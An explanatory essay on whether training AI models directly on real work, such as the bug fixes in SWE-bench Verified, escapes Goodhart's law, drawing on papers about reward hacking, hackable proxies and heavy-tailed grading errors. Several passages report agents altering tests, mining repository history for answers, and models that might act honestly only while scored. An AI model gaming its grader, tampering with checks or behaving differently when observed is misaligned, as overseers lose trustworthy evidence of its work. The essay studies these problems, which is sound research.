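# Whether training AI directly on consequential tasks is benign

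## What does it mean to train an AI on consequential tasks, and what would "benign" mean?

Companies increasingly train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on real work such as repairing software, filing expense reports and building spreadsheets. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people or systems optimize for it. This is a reason to distrust an AI's test scores if its developer trained it on the test. Some people reply that the law doesn't apply when the test is the work that people want done. They think a model that practises repairing software simply gets better at repairing software, so the training is benign.

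A news outlet reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. Barber and Denain cite this report in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people in the trade. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000.

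### An agent that repairs a code library

An agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results to it. Suppose a developer gives an agent a copy of an open-source code library and a user's bug report, and asks it to fix the bug. One such report concerned Django, a library for building websites, which accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The fix is a small change to the pattern Django uses to check usernames.

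The Django fault is one of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Every task comes from a fault that somebody had already reported and fixed in one of 12 Python libraries. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. Each task has some tests that fail on the faulty library and should pass after a correct repair, and others that already pass and should keep passing, which catch repairs that break something else. The agent sees none of the tests and succeeds only if they all pass.

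The tests are the grader, meaning whatever turns an attempt into a score. Other tasks need other graders, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Program code grades quickly and objectively but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second language model with a checklist handles open-ended work better, but its scores vary from run to run and people have to calibrate it. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive.

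Passing the tests is still only a proxy that the developer measures in place of the real goal, a library that works. A sound repair can fail the tests. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so any repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found overly strict tests of this kind in 35.5% of them. Tests can also miss differences in quality. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many different repairs will pass the same tests, and that some are better engineering than others.

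Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the same arrangement to train the model. The model attempts the Django repair many times, and the grader scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Some common versions of the procedure compare attempts at the same task, so they need some attempts to pass and others to fail. This is why Barber and Denain heard that a useful task should yield at least one success in 64 or 128 tries.

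Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards. If an attempt passes the tests by a trick without fixing the fault, the model becomes more likely to use that trick again. Researchers call this reward hacking, or taking a grader shortcut, and the interviewees said resistance to it is the most important quality of a training task.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, stated the original idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The economist Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that wants slower population growth might therefore restrict the sale of rings, but couples would marry without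 them, or have children without marrying, and the regularity would disappear. The regularity was real, as Steele stresses, but it depended on the circumstances in which people had been buying rings, and the policy changed them.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on auditing in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them. This can happen without anyone cheating, and even if the students know more than their predecessors did.

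In the code-repair example, the regularity is that agents that pass more tests also repair more faults, and training puts pressure on that regularity. The reply to Goodhart's law starts from a difference between this case and the rings. Rings do not produce children, so a government cannot control births by controlling rings. Django's users want faults repaired, so a developer who makes an agent better at repairing them acts directly on the goal. How well this answers the law depends on how a measure diverges from a goal, and later writers have formally distinguished several ways this can happen.

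### Component skills and consequential tasks

The reply does not cover every benchmark. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a program checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Nobody needs the answers, so the score matters only as a sign of the ability to reason through several steps. GSM8K is therefore a component-skill benchmark, meaning a test of one ability that is thought to contribute to useful work. Most benchmarks have been closer to this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

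A consequential task is one whose completion matters in itself. Interest in building benchmarks from such tasks is partly due to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which invited proposals for such benchmarks in 2023. Experts at the time disagreed widely about how much agents would soon be able to do, and scores on existing benchmarks did not resolve the disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 7.5% among the third of participants most worried about AI and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet both groups predicted the same scores for 2030, about 87% and 89%, on two well-known question-answering benchmarks.

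Open Philanthropy set three criteria:

- Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the closeness of a measurement to the concept behind it. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives has low construct validity as a measure of well-being if unhappy people tend to give cheerful answers. Here the concept was the effect that agents would have on the world in the near future, so the funder preferred tasks from real professions and held games such as chess to a higher bar.
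- Consequential tasks had to make up at least the hardest part of the benchmark. The model case was a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system has to make a million dollars. A more modest standard was work that takes an expert in a common and well-paid profession a few hours or more.
- A continuous scale means that scores climb gradually as agents improve. Several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, which is poor warning. Partial credit and a spread of easy and hard tasks might help, though the funder admitted to being unsure how to achieve this.

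In exchange, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up low cost, exact reproducibility and a large number of tasks, among other things. It would accept suites of only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, because highly consequential tasks are hard to devise and run. It closed the request in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

This plan was meant for measuring agents, and it fits training less well. A suite of ten or twenty tasks leaves a developer very few to hold out of training for an unbiased score. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that it was focusing less on contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. It also considered whether such benchmarks might bring dangerous AI sooner, and judged that the benefits outweighed that risk.

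Open Philanthropy used "consequential" to describe the size of a task's effect, and a one-line repair to Django hardly counts by that standard. The reply to Goodhart's law needs a weaker condition, that people want the work for its own sake, however small it is. A repair to Django met that condition before the fault was fixed. But people had fixed all 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified before anyone turned them into test items, so nobody needs those repairs again. They are useful to a developer because they represent faults that nobody has fixed yet.

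Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that most benchmarks so far have tested fairly narrow tasks, and names three that set larger or more open-ended work. In MirrorCode, an AI writes large software packages from scratch, though in a highly structured setting. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI does real projects from freelancing websites, and people compare its work with a human's. Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

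### How a developer optimizes against a task

The most direct way to train an AI on consequential tasks is to use the tasks themselves. The developer can run RL on the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, or train the model to imitate successful attempts at repairing them. Developers can also train on these tasks by accident, because many of them collect public code for training, and the libraries behind the benchmark are public, along with their faults and repairs.

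A more careful developer holds the 500 faults out of training and trains on similar ones from other libraries. An industry now builds such tasks, and the same task can be used for training or benchmarking. An employee of one startup that makes them told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

Developers can also use the score to guide development when no benchmark task is used in training. A developer who produces several versions of a model and keeps the one that passes the most tests has selected for whatever raises the score, including luck and quirks of the tests as well as skill. Anthropic recommends evaluations to product teams partly because they give researchers a metric to optimize against.

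Finally, the developer can leave the model unchanged and tune the software around it, including the instructions, the tools, and the limit on how much text the model may read and write. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that in February 2026 the organisation overhauled this software and its limits, reran key models, and found that they performed significantly better. The score therefore depends on both the model and its software, and can rise without the model having learned anything.

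### Four senses of "benign"

Somebody who calls this kind of training benign may mean any of four things:

- The work really improves. The agent repairs more faults than before, including faults it has never met.
- The score stays informative, so that an outsider can still judge from it how good the agent is.
- The model learns no unwanted conduct, such as tampering with tests or misleading the people it works for.
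- The added capability does no harm in the world.

These are separate claims, and one can be true of the code-repair agent while another is false, for example if the agent has memorized repairs. In early 2026, OpenAI probed three models for traces of the benchmark. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fault report and the repair word for word, including the new pattern. An agent that has memorized that repair can pass the tests without tampering with anything or hurting anyone, yet be no better at fixing the next fault a user reports.

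If the developer trains on the 500 faults and thousands of others, and the agent becomes much better at repairs of every kind, its score on the 500 still mixes skill with memory, and an outsider cannot separate the two. OpenAI came to a similar view of the whole field after the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it stopped reporting the score. Agents may well have been getting better at repairing software during those months, but the benchmark could no longer show by how much.

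Training can make an AI more skilled and also make it behave worse. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reports that agents working on SWE-bench Verified searched a library's stored history and found information about its future state, which can include the human repair. The evaluation organisation METR has seen models alter the tests or the scoring code in other software tasks. If training rewards such shortcuts, an agent may learn both to repair more faults and to cheat whenever a repair is hard. Epoch AI guards against copying in its own tests by deleting the later history and cutting off the network, but an agent that learned to cheat in training may still do so elsewhere. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, points to work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as buggy code, and found misconduct in unrelated areas. They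 chose bad examples on purpose, so their result shows that the effects of narrow training can spread, but not how often ordinary training on repairs would cause this.

Training can lead to harm even when everything else has gone well, because the knowledge an agent needs to find and close security holes is also useful to an attacker. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security holes. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. An earlier Anthropic model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Epoch AI, which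 gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check such claims, also judged the model a major advance in exploit development. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a transition that may be rough. This danger is not an example of Goodhart's law, because it would remain even if every test measured exactly what the developer wanted.

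## Why would the problem disappear when the measured task is the goal?

The reply to Goodhart's law can be written as a short proof. Let x stand for anything the model could do when given a task, V(x) for the value of the result to people, and M(x) for the score. If M(x) = V(x) for every x, then whatever earns the highest score also has the highest value, and training that raises the average score raises the average value by the same amount. A policy could break the correlation between wedding rings and births because they are different things, but M and V are the same quantity.

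People who build AI products and benchmarks make similar arguments. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the editor's built-in agent partly on the reactions of live users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor engineers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model with a higher reward is better "by definition", provided that the reward reflects what users want. They add that models are good at reward hacking. In the talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026), of the benchmark builder Surge, blames misleading scores on the gap between benchmarks and human preferences, and wants benchmark makers to close it by building measures worth optimizing.

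The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the premise holding "for every x". A developer can compare M with V only on attempts that someone has examined, and training produces attempts unlike those. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trained model is a policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between M and V across some reference set of outcomes does not establish that the policy with the highest M has the highest V. According to the same paper, this does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful under optimization pressure. Whether one does depends on the measure, the environment and what the policy can do.

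### Five premises

For consequential tasks, V is the value of all the work that a model will do once people use it. M is only an average score on perhaps a few hundred tasks in a test or training environment. A developer who uses M in place of V makes four substitutions: completed tasks in place of everything people want, a sample of tasks in place of all tasks, a grader's verdict in place of real success, and a test environment in place of the real one. The argument holds only if each substitution is harmless, which gives four premises, and a fifth premise matters only for measurement.

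- Whole goal means that completing the task is all that people want from the work. It fails if Django's users also want code that the next programmer can read, and the tests ignore readability.
- Representative sample means that the scored tasks stand for the rest of the work. It fails if an agent has memorized the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, or has learned habits that suit only those 12 libraries.
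- Faithful grader means that the grader rewards real success and nothing else. It fails if a trick passes the tests. It also fails if the tests reject a sound repair, though this usually does less damage.
- Matching conditions means that tested work resembles deployed work, both in the situations the model meets and in how it behaves. It fails if the live software has impatient users and confidential data that the test copy lacks.
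- Surviving independent signal means that after training, somebody still has evidence of progress that nobody used as a target. An agent can improve without such evidence, but nobody could then tell by how much, or check whether the other premises hold.

Training really improves the work if four assumptions hold exactly: the measured task is the whole goal, the sample is representative, the grader is faithful and the conditions match. It also teaches no unwanted conduct, provided such conduct lowers V. The agent could still do harm in the world, because V may include only value to the customer. For example, an agent that is excellent at breaking into computers is valuable to a thief.

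### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. All four disappear if the measure M equals the goal V for everything the model could do. But they depend on different premises, and some can still occur when the measure appears to match the goal very closely.

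The regressional effect comes from noise. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure M as the goal V plus random noise. An attempt with a very high score probably has a high value, but it probably also had good luck, so its value tends to be lower than its score. They call this the most fundamental of the effects because any inexact measure produces it. With code repair, the luck may come from the grading, for instance if a second language model scores the same answer differently each time. It may also come from the choice of tasks, if one version of an agent happens to suit the 500 faults. The effect therefore depends on how faithful the grader is and how representative the sample is, and only an exact match between measure and goal removes it entirely.

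The extremal effect arises when optimization pushes the measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal as it did before. This can happen because the measure was a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary cases, or because the world works differently at the extreme. One of the paper's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Software tests may have similar limits, because people write them with ordinary human mistakes in mind and a heavily trained agent may produce programs that no person would. The faithful grader condition must therefore hold for the strangest attempts the agent can produce, and the representative sample condition fails if the extreme cases never come up in testing.

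The causal effect occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' marks doesn't change what the pupils know. An agent can do the same by editing its own tests, so a faithful grader has to account for tampering with the grader as well as attempts at the task. A teacher can also drill general exam technique, which raises marks on two different exams and makes the marks on one a worse guide to how much a pupil knows of the material on the other. This threatens the independent signal that remains, because a second benchmark is a poor check on the first if training improved a trick that helps with both.

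In another of their causal examples, the problem arises even though the measure has no error. Somebody uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one place that they slow the wind. Similarly, an agent that many people use may change the work it was trained for. Matching the test conditions to the work would then fail, even if the test had perfectly copied the work as it was before.

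The adversarial effect requires another party with aims of its own. In the standard illustration, which may not be historical, British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The authorities wanted fewer living cobras but paid for dead ones, so the policy failed. If they could have paid for the fall in the number of cobras, the hunters' greed would not have mattered. Part of the argument's appeal is that when M equals V, an agent that cares only about its score does the same work as one that cares about its users. But an agent that looks for gaps between M and V will find some that chance would miss, so a faithful grader must withstand a deliberate search. An agent with other aims might also work honestly while it is being scored and pursue those aims afterwards, in which case the assumption of matching conditions would fail.

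### How exact must the match be?

M can differ from V as long as it ranks policies in the same order. For example, doubling every score leaves the training target unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly counts a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true ordering.

A proxy might also be safe without matching the true reward exactly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. When a pair is hackable, switching from one of those policies to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

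Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room fully or leaves it alone. The proxy misses some good work, but a higher proxy reward never means a dirtier house. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Small differences in value matter too. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

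Even the proxy that omits only the kitchen becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else earns an average of 0.6 in both proxy and true reward. Another robot, which cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, averages 0.5 in proxy reward but 1.5 in true reward. The worse robot therefore scores higher on the proxy.

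Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward. The theorem also holds when only policies that already score well are considered. But if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found. The theorem about all policies fits language models better, because a language model picks its words at random from a distribution, and training adjusts that distribution in small steps.

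The result rules out a guarantee, but it does not imply that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal, including ones that no training run would encounter. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because a robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a very high true one, but that case is no cause for concern. They suggest that later work should examine how likely an agent is to encounter a harmful reversal and how large the loss would be.

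They also conclude that if the reward for one narrow task is treated as a proxy for everything people value, the reward and those values are bound to be a hackable pair, so people can't reward an AI for that task without risking other things they care about. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a limited set of measured qualities must put too little effort into those the measure omits.

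Matching training conditions to real ones faces a similar difficulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* assumes that the reward is correct but the model of the environment may be wrong, as when a simulated office responds differently from a real one. When an agent can choose from a large set of policies, some pair of policies will again be in the wrong order, unless the two environments rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. Restricting the agent to a finite list no longer guarantees a safe alternative. A short horizon does help, because if consequences far in the future count for little enough, the loss from any reversal stays below a chosen amount. Consequential tasks tend to lack this protection, because a business or a large software project depends on what happens over months.

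### Why a proxy can help at first and then hurt

If a perfect ranking is out of reach, what happens on the way to the highest score matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why a proxy often works for a while. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

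Training begins somewhere inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this movement also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go any further that way, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. This can happen again at each new face, but it is less likely when the angle is smaller.

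The comments under *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on an online forum, suggest a simple model with two quantities. Let x be how well an agent's repairs work and y how readable they are. Suppose users value x + y, the tests measure only x, and limited effort keeps x² + y² at or below 2. An agent that starts at x = 0 and y = 1 has a value of 1. Training can raise x without lowering y until both are 1, which gives the highest possible value, 2. After that, x can rise only if y falls. If training continues until the test score is as high as possible, x is about 1.41, y is 0, and the value is 1.41, which is higher than at the start but lower than when x and y were both 1.

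*Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet nail factories that were judged by the number of nails they made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because machines affect the factory's output only through that number. It is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, because a smaller mould yields more nails by making them smaller. A proxy is safe for a decision if it is a bottleneck, meaning that the decision affects the goal only through the proxy. The essay also explains why trade-offs are common in practice. People quickly adopt any change that improves one thing without making another worse, so most working systems have few such changes left, and improving one measure means making something else worse.

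Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward falls by training agents in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. They paired true rewards with proxies at different distances and increased the optimization pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate for real work, but it indicates that the pattern is neither inevitable nor rare.

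They also showed that a developer who knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can calculate a stopping point before which no true reward within that limit would have fallen. In their experiments, stopping there prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because the method guards against the worst case and the true reward would often have kept rising. The developer also has to know how wrong the proxy could be, which is hard to find out without some independent signal.

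*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar result about capability. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the status quo, however little information the developer can supply. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. On this account, the same training task could be beneficial for one model and dangerous for a more capable one.

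### Ordinary noise and rare large errors

There is a good case that ordinary grading errors do little harm. *Constructing Goodhart* quotes the commenter John Maxwell, who argued that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, people are "still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". The highest-scoring attempt probably benefited from lucky grading errors, but it was probably also a good attempt.

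Grading errors can reduce the value of the selected attempt only slightly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n. Suppose also that the attempts' values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect grader, the selected attempt has an expected value of about 3.2. If the grader adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the scores is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Value contributes 1 of that 1.25, so an attempt's expected value is 1/1.25, or 0.8, of its score. The highest score averages about 3.6, so the selected attempt's expected value is about 2.9.

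A developer who trusts the score will overestimate the highest-scoring attempt, but that attempt is still far better than an average one. More attempts continue to help. The highest-scoring of 10 attempts has an expected value of 1.4 with the noisy grader and 1.5 with a perfect one. In this model, noise reduces the improvement by about a tenth, however many attempts the agent makes.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign Goodhart. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal keeps rising without limit, while the correlation between goal and measure among the remaining candidates falls towards zero. In the example, attempts with high scores are still good, but the score becomes less useful for ranking the best ones. "Benign" could mean that the work keeps improving or that the score stays informative, and the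 first can hold without the second.

The result is different if a few errors are very large. Such errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, where an error of more than four standard deviations in one direction is about 700 times less likely than one of more than two. In a power-law distribution, each doubling of an error's size divides its probability by the same factor, so huge errors are uncommon but far from negligible. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest score among thousands of attempts probably belongs to an attempt that has a huge error and may have only ordinary value.

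In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several cases in which the error is independent of the goal. When the goal and the error were both normally distributed, they found only a very weak Goodhart effect. When the goal was limited to between 0 and 1 and the error followed a power law, stricter selection first raised the expected goal, then lowered it until the result was no better than choosing at random. They suggest that in such conditions, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when goal and measure have a correlation of 0.9, as can keeping fewer than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

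Choosing the top 0.1% worked well in the best-of-1,000 example, even though the correlation there is only 0.89. The difference is in the rare large errors, which hardly affect an ordinary correlation. So a developer who checks a few hundred typical attempts and finds the grader nearly always right has learned little about what will happen after heavy optimization.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the top candidates. This favours some consequential tasks. Profit may be such a goal, since a few businesses make enormously more than the rest. If an agent's bank balance shows a million dollars, the cause is more likely to be a good business than a bookkeeping error, at least if the agent can't falsify the accounts.

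Their simulation of a recommendation system, which concerns matching conditions, is less reassuring. The simulated user's tastes drifted towards whatever the system had already shown. The measure correctly recorded the user's original taste but underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the goal and the measure had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal. They present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real systems.

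*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), applies the analysis to training language models with RL. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, hoping to limit the damage from a flawed reward. If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing this penalty lets the true value grow without limit. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies stay close to the original model and earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful.

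Kwa and colleagues then examined two open-source reward models, models trained to predict human ratings, and found that their rewards looked light-tailed, which is some evidence for the optimistic side. But they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice, and dependence can change the outcome. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors go mainly to attempts of low value, and there optimizing hardest drives the goal to its minimum. Grader shortcuts resemble this case, because an attempt that takes one earns a high score without doing the work.

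### When one attempt in 100 takes a shortcut

If each attempt by the agent that makes many attempts has a 1% chance of taking a shortcut that outscores every honest attempt, the winner is a shortcut if any attempt takes one. The probability of this in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and more than 99.9% for 1,000. The table also assumes that a shortcut is worth 0, the same as an average honest attempt.

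| Attempts | Winner's expected value, perfect grader | Noisy grader | Noisy grader with shortcuts | Chance that the winner is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

With shortcuts, the winner's expected value peaks at about 1.4, after 20 to 25 attempts, and then declines. Goodhart's law predicts this rise and fall, which occurs here even though the grader is seriously wrong about only one attempt in 100. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general rule that, as attempts multiply, the chance that the top-scoring one is correct approaches the share of correct attempts in the highest band of scores. In this example, that band contains only shortcuts.

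Most software tests either pass or fail an attempt, so a correct repair and a shortcut can get the same top score. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this case too. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. If the agent makes n attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, the submission is correct with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). More attempts never lower this probability, but they can't raise it above a/s, the share of passing attempts that are correct.

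The ceiling is lower for harder tasks. Suppose the tests pass every correct repair and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of the agent's attempts are correct, about 90% of the attempts that pass are correct. If only 2% of its attempts are correct, that share falls to 29%, because there are so many more wrong attempts. The same tests can therefore be reliable enough for grading easy repairs but unreliable for hard ones, which a developer most wants the agent to learn.

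Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed such ceilings in practice. They had models of varying strength write short programs, then ran a much more thorough set of tests on those that passed a benchmark's usual tests. Among the programs that passed the usual tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Even unlimited attempts by some weak models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model. When they counted the harm done by wrong programs that pass, such as letting a bug into live software, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if attempts cost nothing.

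Best-of-n doesn't change the model, but RL reinforces a winning shortcut, so the next round of attempts contains more shortcuts. If 2 in 100 attempts use a shortcut, the chance that at least one of 10 attempts does is already 18%. So training can reach the bad end of the table with only a few attempts per task, although a developer can correct the grader if they notice the shortcut in time.

### A machine-checked proof

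The argument does hold for a machine-checked proof of a theorem stated in advance. A mathematician writes the theorem in a formal language, an AI writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as their example of a verifier without false positives, since any proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. If the checker rejects a valid proof, perhaps because it runs out of time, the AI can try again. If the mathematician wants to know only whether this theorem is true, the "whole goal" condition holds, because the task is not a sample of some wider body of work. The "matching conditions" condition holds as well, because a proof that is valid during training is valid everywhere. However many attempts the AI makes, and however strange its methods, a proof that passes is what the mathematician asked for, as long as the formal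 statement means what the mathematician intended. The proof may still be so obscure that nobody learns anything else from it.

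## Is a consequential task the whole of what people want?

Mustafa Suleyman's test, in which an AI has to make a million dollars, is about as consequential as a task can be. As Fortune (2023) described it, the AI would start with $100,000, devise a product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and sell the product. The AI is scored on the money it makes, which is what a business owner wants, so the measure and the goal seem to match.

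But most owners would also expect the agent to obey the law, tell customers the truth and sell nothing dangerous, and a bank balance records none of this. An agent that takes payment for goods it never ships gets the same score as one that ships a good product if they end with the same balance, and it may get there sooner. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes a later, narrower version of Suleyman's test, in which the agent has to make the money "legally". To check this, somebody would have to examine how the agent made the money, since the balance shows only the amount. The legal requirement also doesn't rule out conduct that is legal but unwelcome, such as ignoring complaints from customers who are unlikely to sue.

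In a real market, the balance reflects some of what it would otherwise leave out, because cheated customers stop buying and courts fine companies. But this corrects only for misconduct that other people discover before the scoring date and that costs the business more than it earned. Price-fixing is a harder case because the owner may profit while customers pay higher prices, so an owner who knew about it might prefer to leave the score as it is.

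### Rewarding one duty and not another

Economists met this problem in the design of pay. Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and pupils' speaking and writing, because the tests covered only basic skills. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model in which the opponents can be right. In the model, a worker divides a single supply of attention among several duties. A reward for one duty makes attention to it more profitable, so the worker gives less to the others.

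They apply this to a builder who is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder neglects these entirely. On a fixed wage, the builder will work a certain number of hours and is willing to divide them as the owner asks, having no preference about how they are divided. With a bonus for punctuality, the builder would attend only to finishing on time. The best contract of this kind therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus. In a related case, the best reward for a useful duty is zero even though the owner can measure that duty perfectly. So grading one part of the work perfectly doesn't solve the problem, because the problem comes from the part that nobody grades.

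Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied pay that depends on something other than the employer's real objective. Such pay generally fails to produce the best possible work, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk, and how badly it fails depends on how the measure relates to the objective. The measure distorts behaviour when the actions that raise it differ from the actions that raise value. For an agent that runs a shop, hard bargaining raises both the balance and the value to the owner. Inventing a rival's offer also raises the balance, but an honest owner doesn't want it. The agent has a reason to lie because the lie is profitable, not because other work leaves it too little attention for honesty.

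Omitting part of what people want from the reward can make the result worthless. Suppose an agent has ten hours to spend on a piece of software, h on output and 10 − h on checking. The result is worth √(h(10 − h)), because software is useless if nobody has written it or nobody has checked it. If only output earns a reward, the agent chooses h = 10 and the value is 0, whereas the maximum value is 5, at h = 5. If the agent starts at h = 2 and training gradually raises h, the value rises from 4 to 5 at h = 5, then falls.

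A developer can't copy the builder's fixed wage, because reinforcement learning can't learn from a reward that never varies. The nearest equivalent is to leave output out of the training reward and rely on whatever balance between output and checking the model already has. But then the developer is no longer training directly on consequential tasks, which is the practice the argument is meant to defend.

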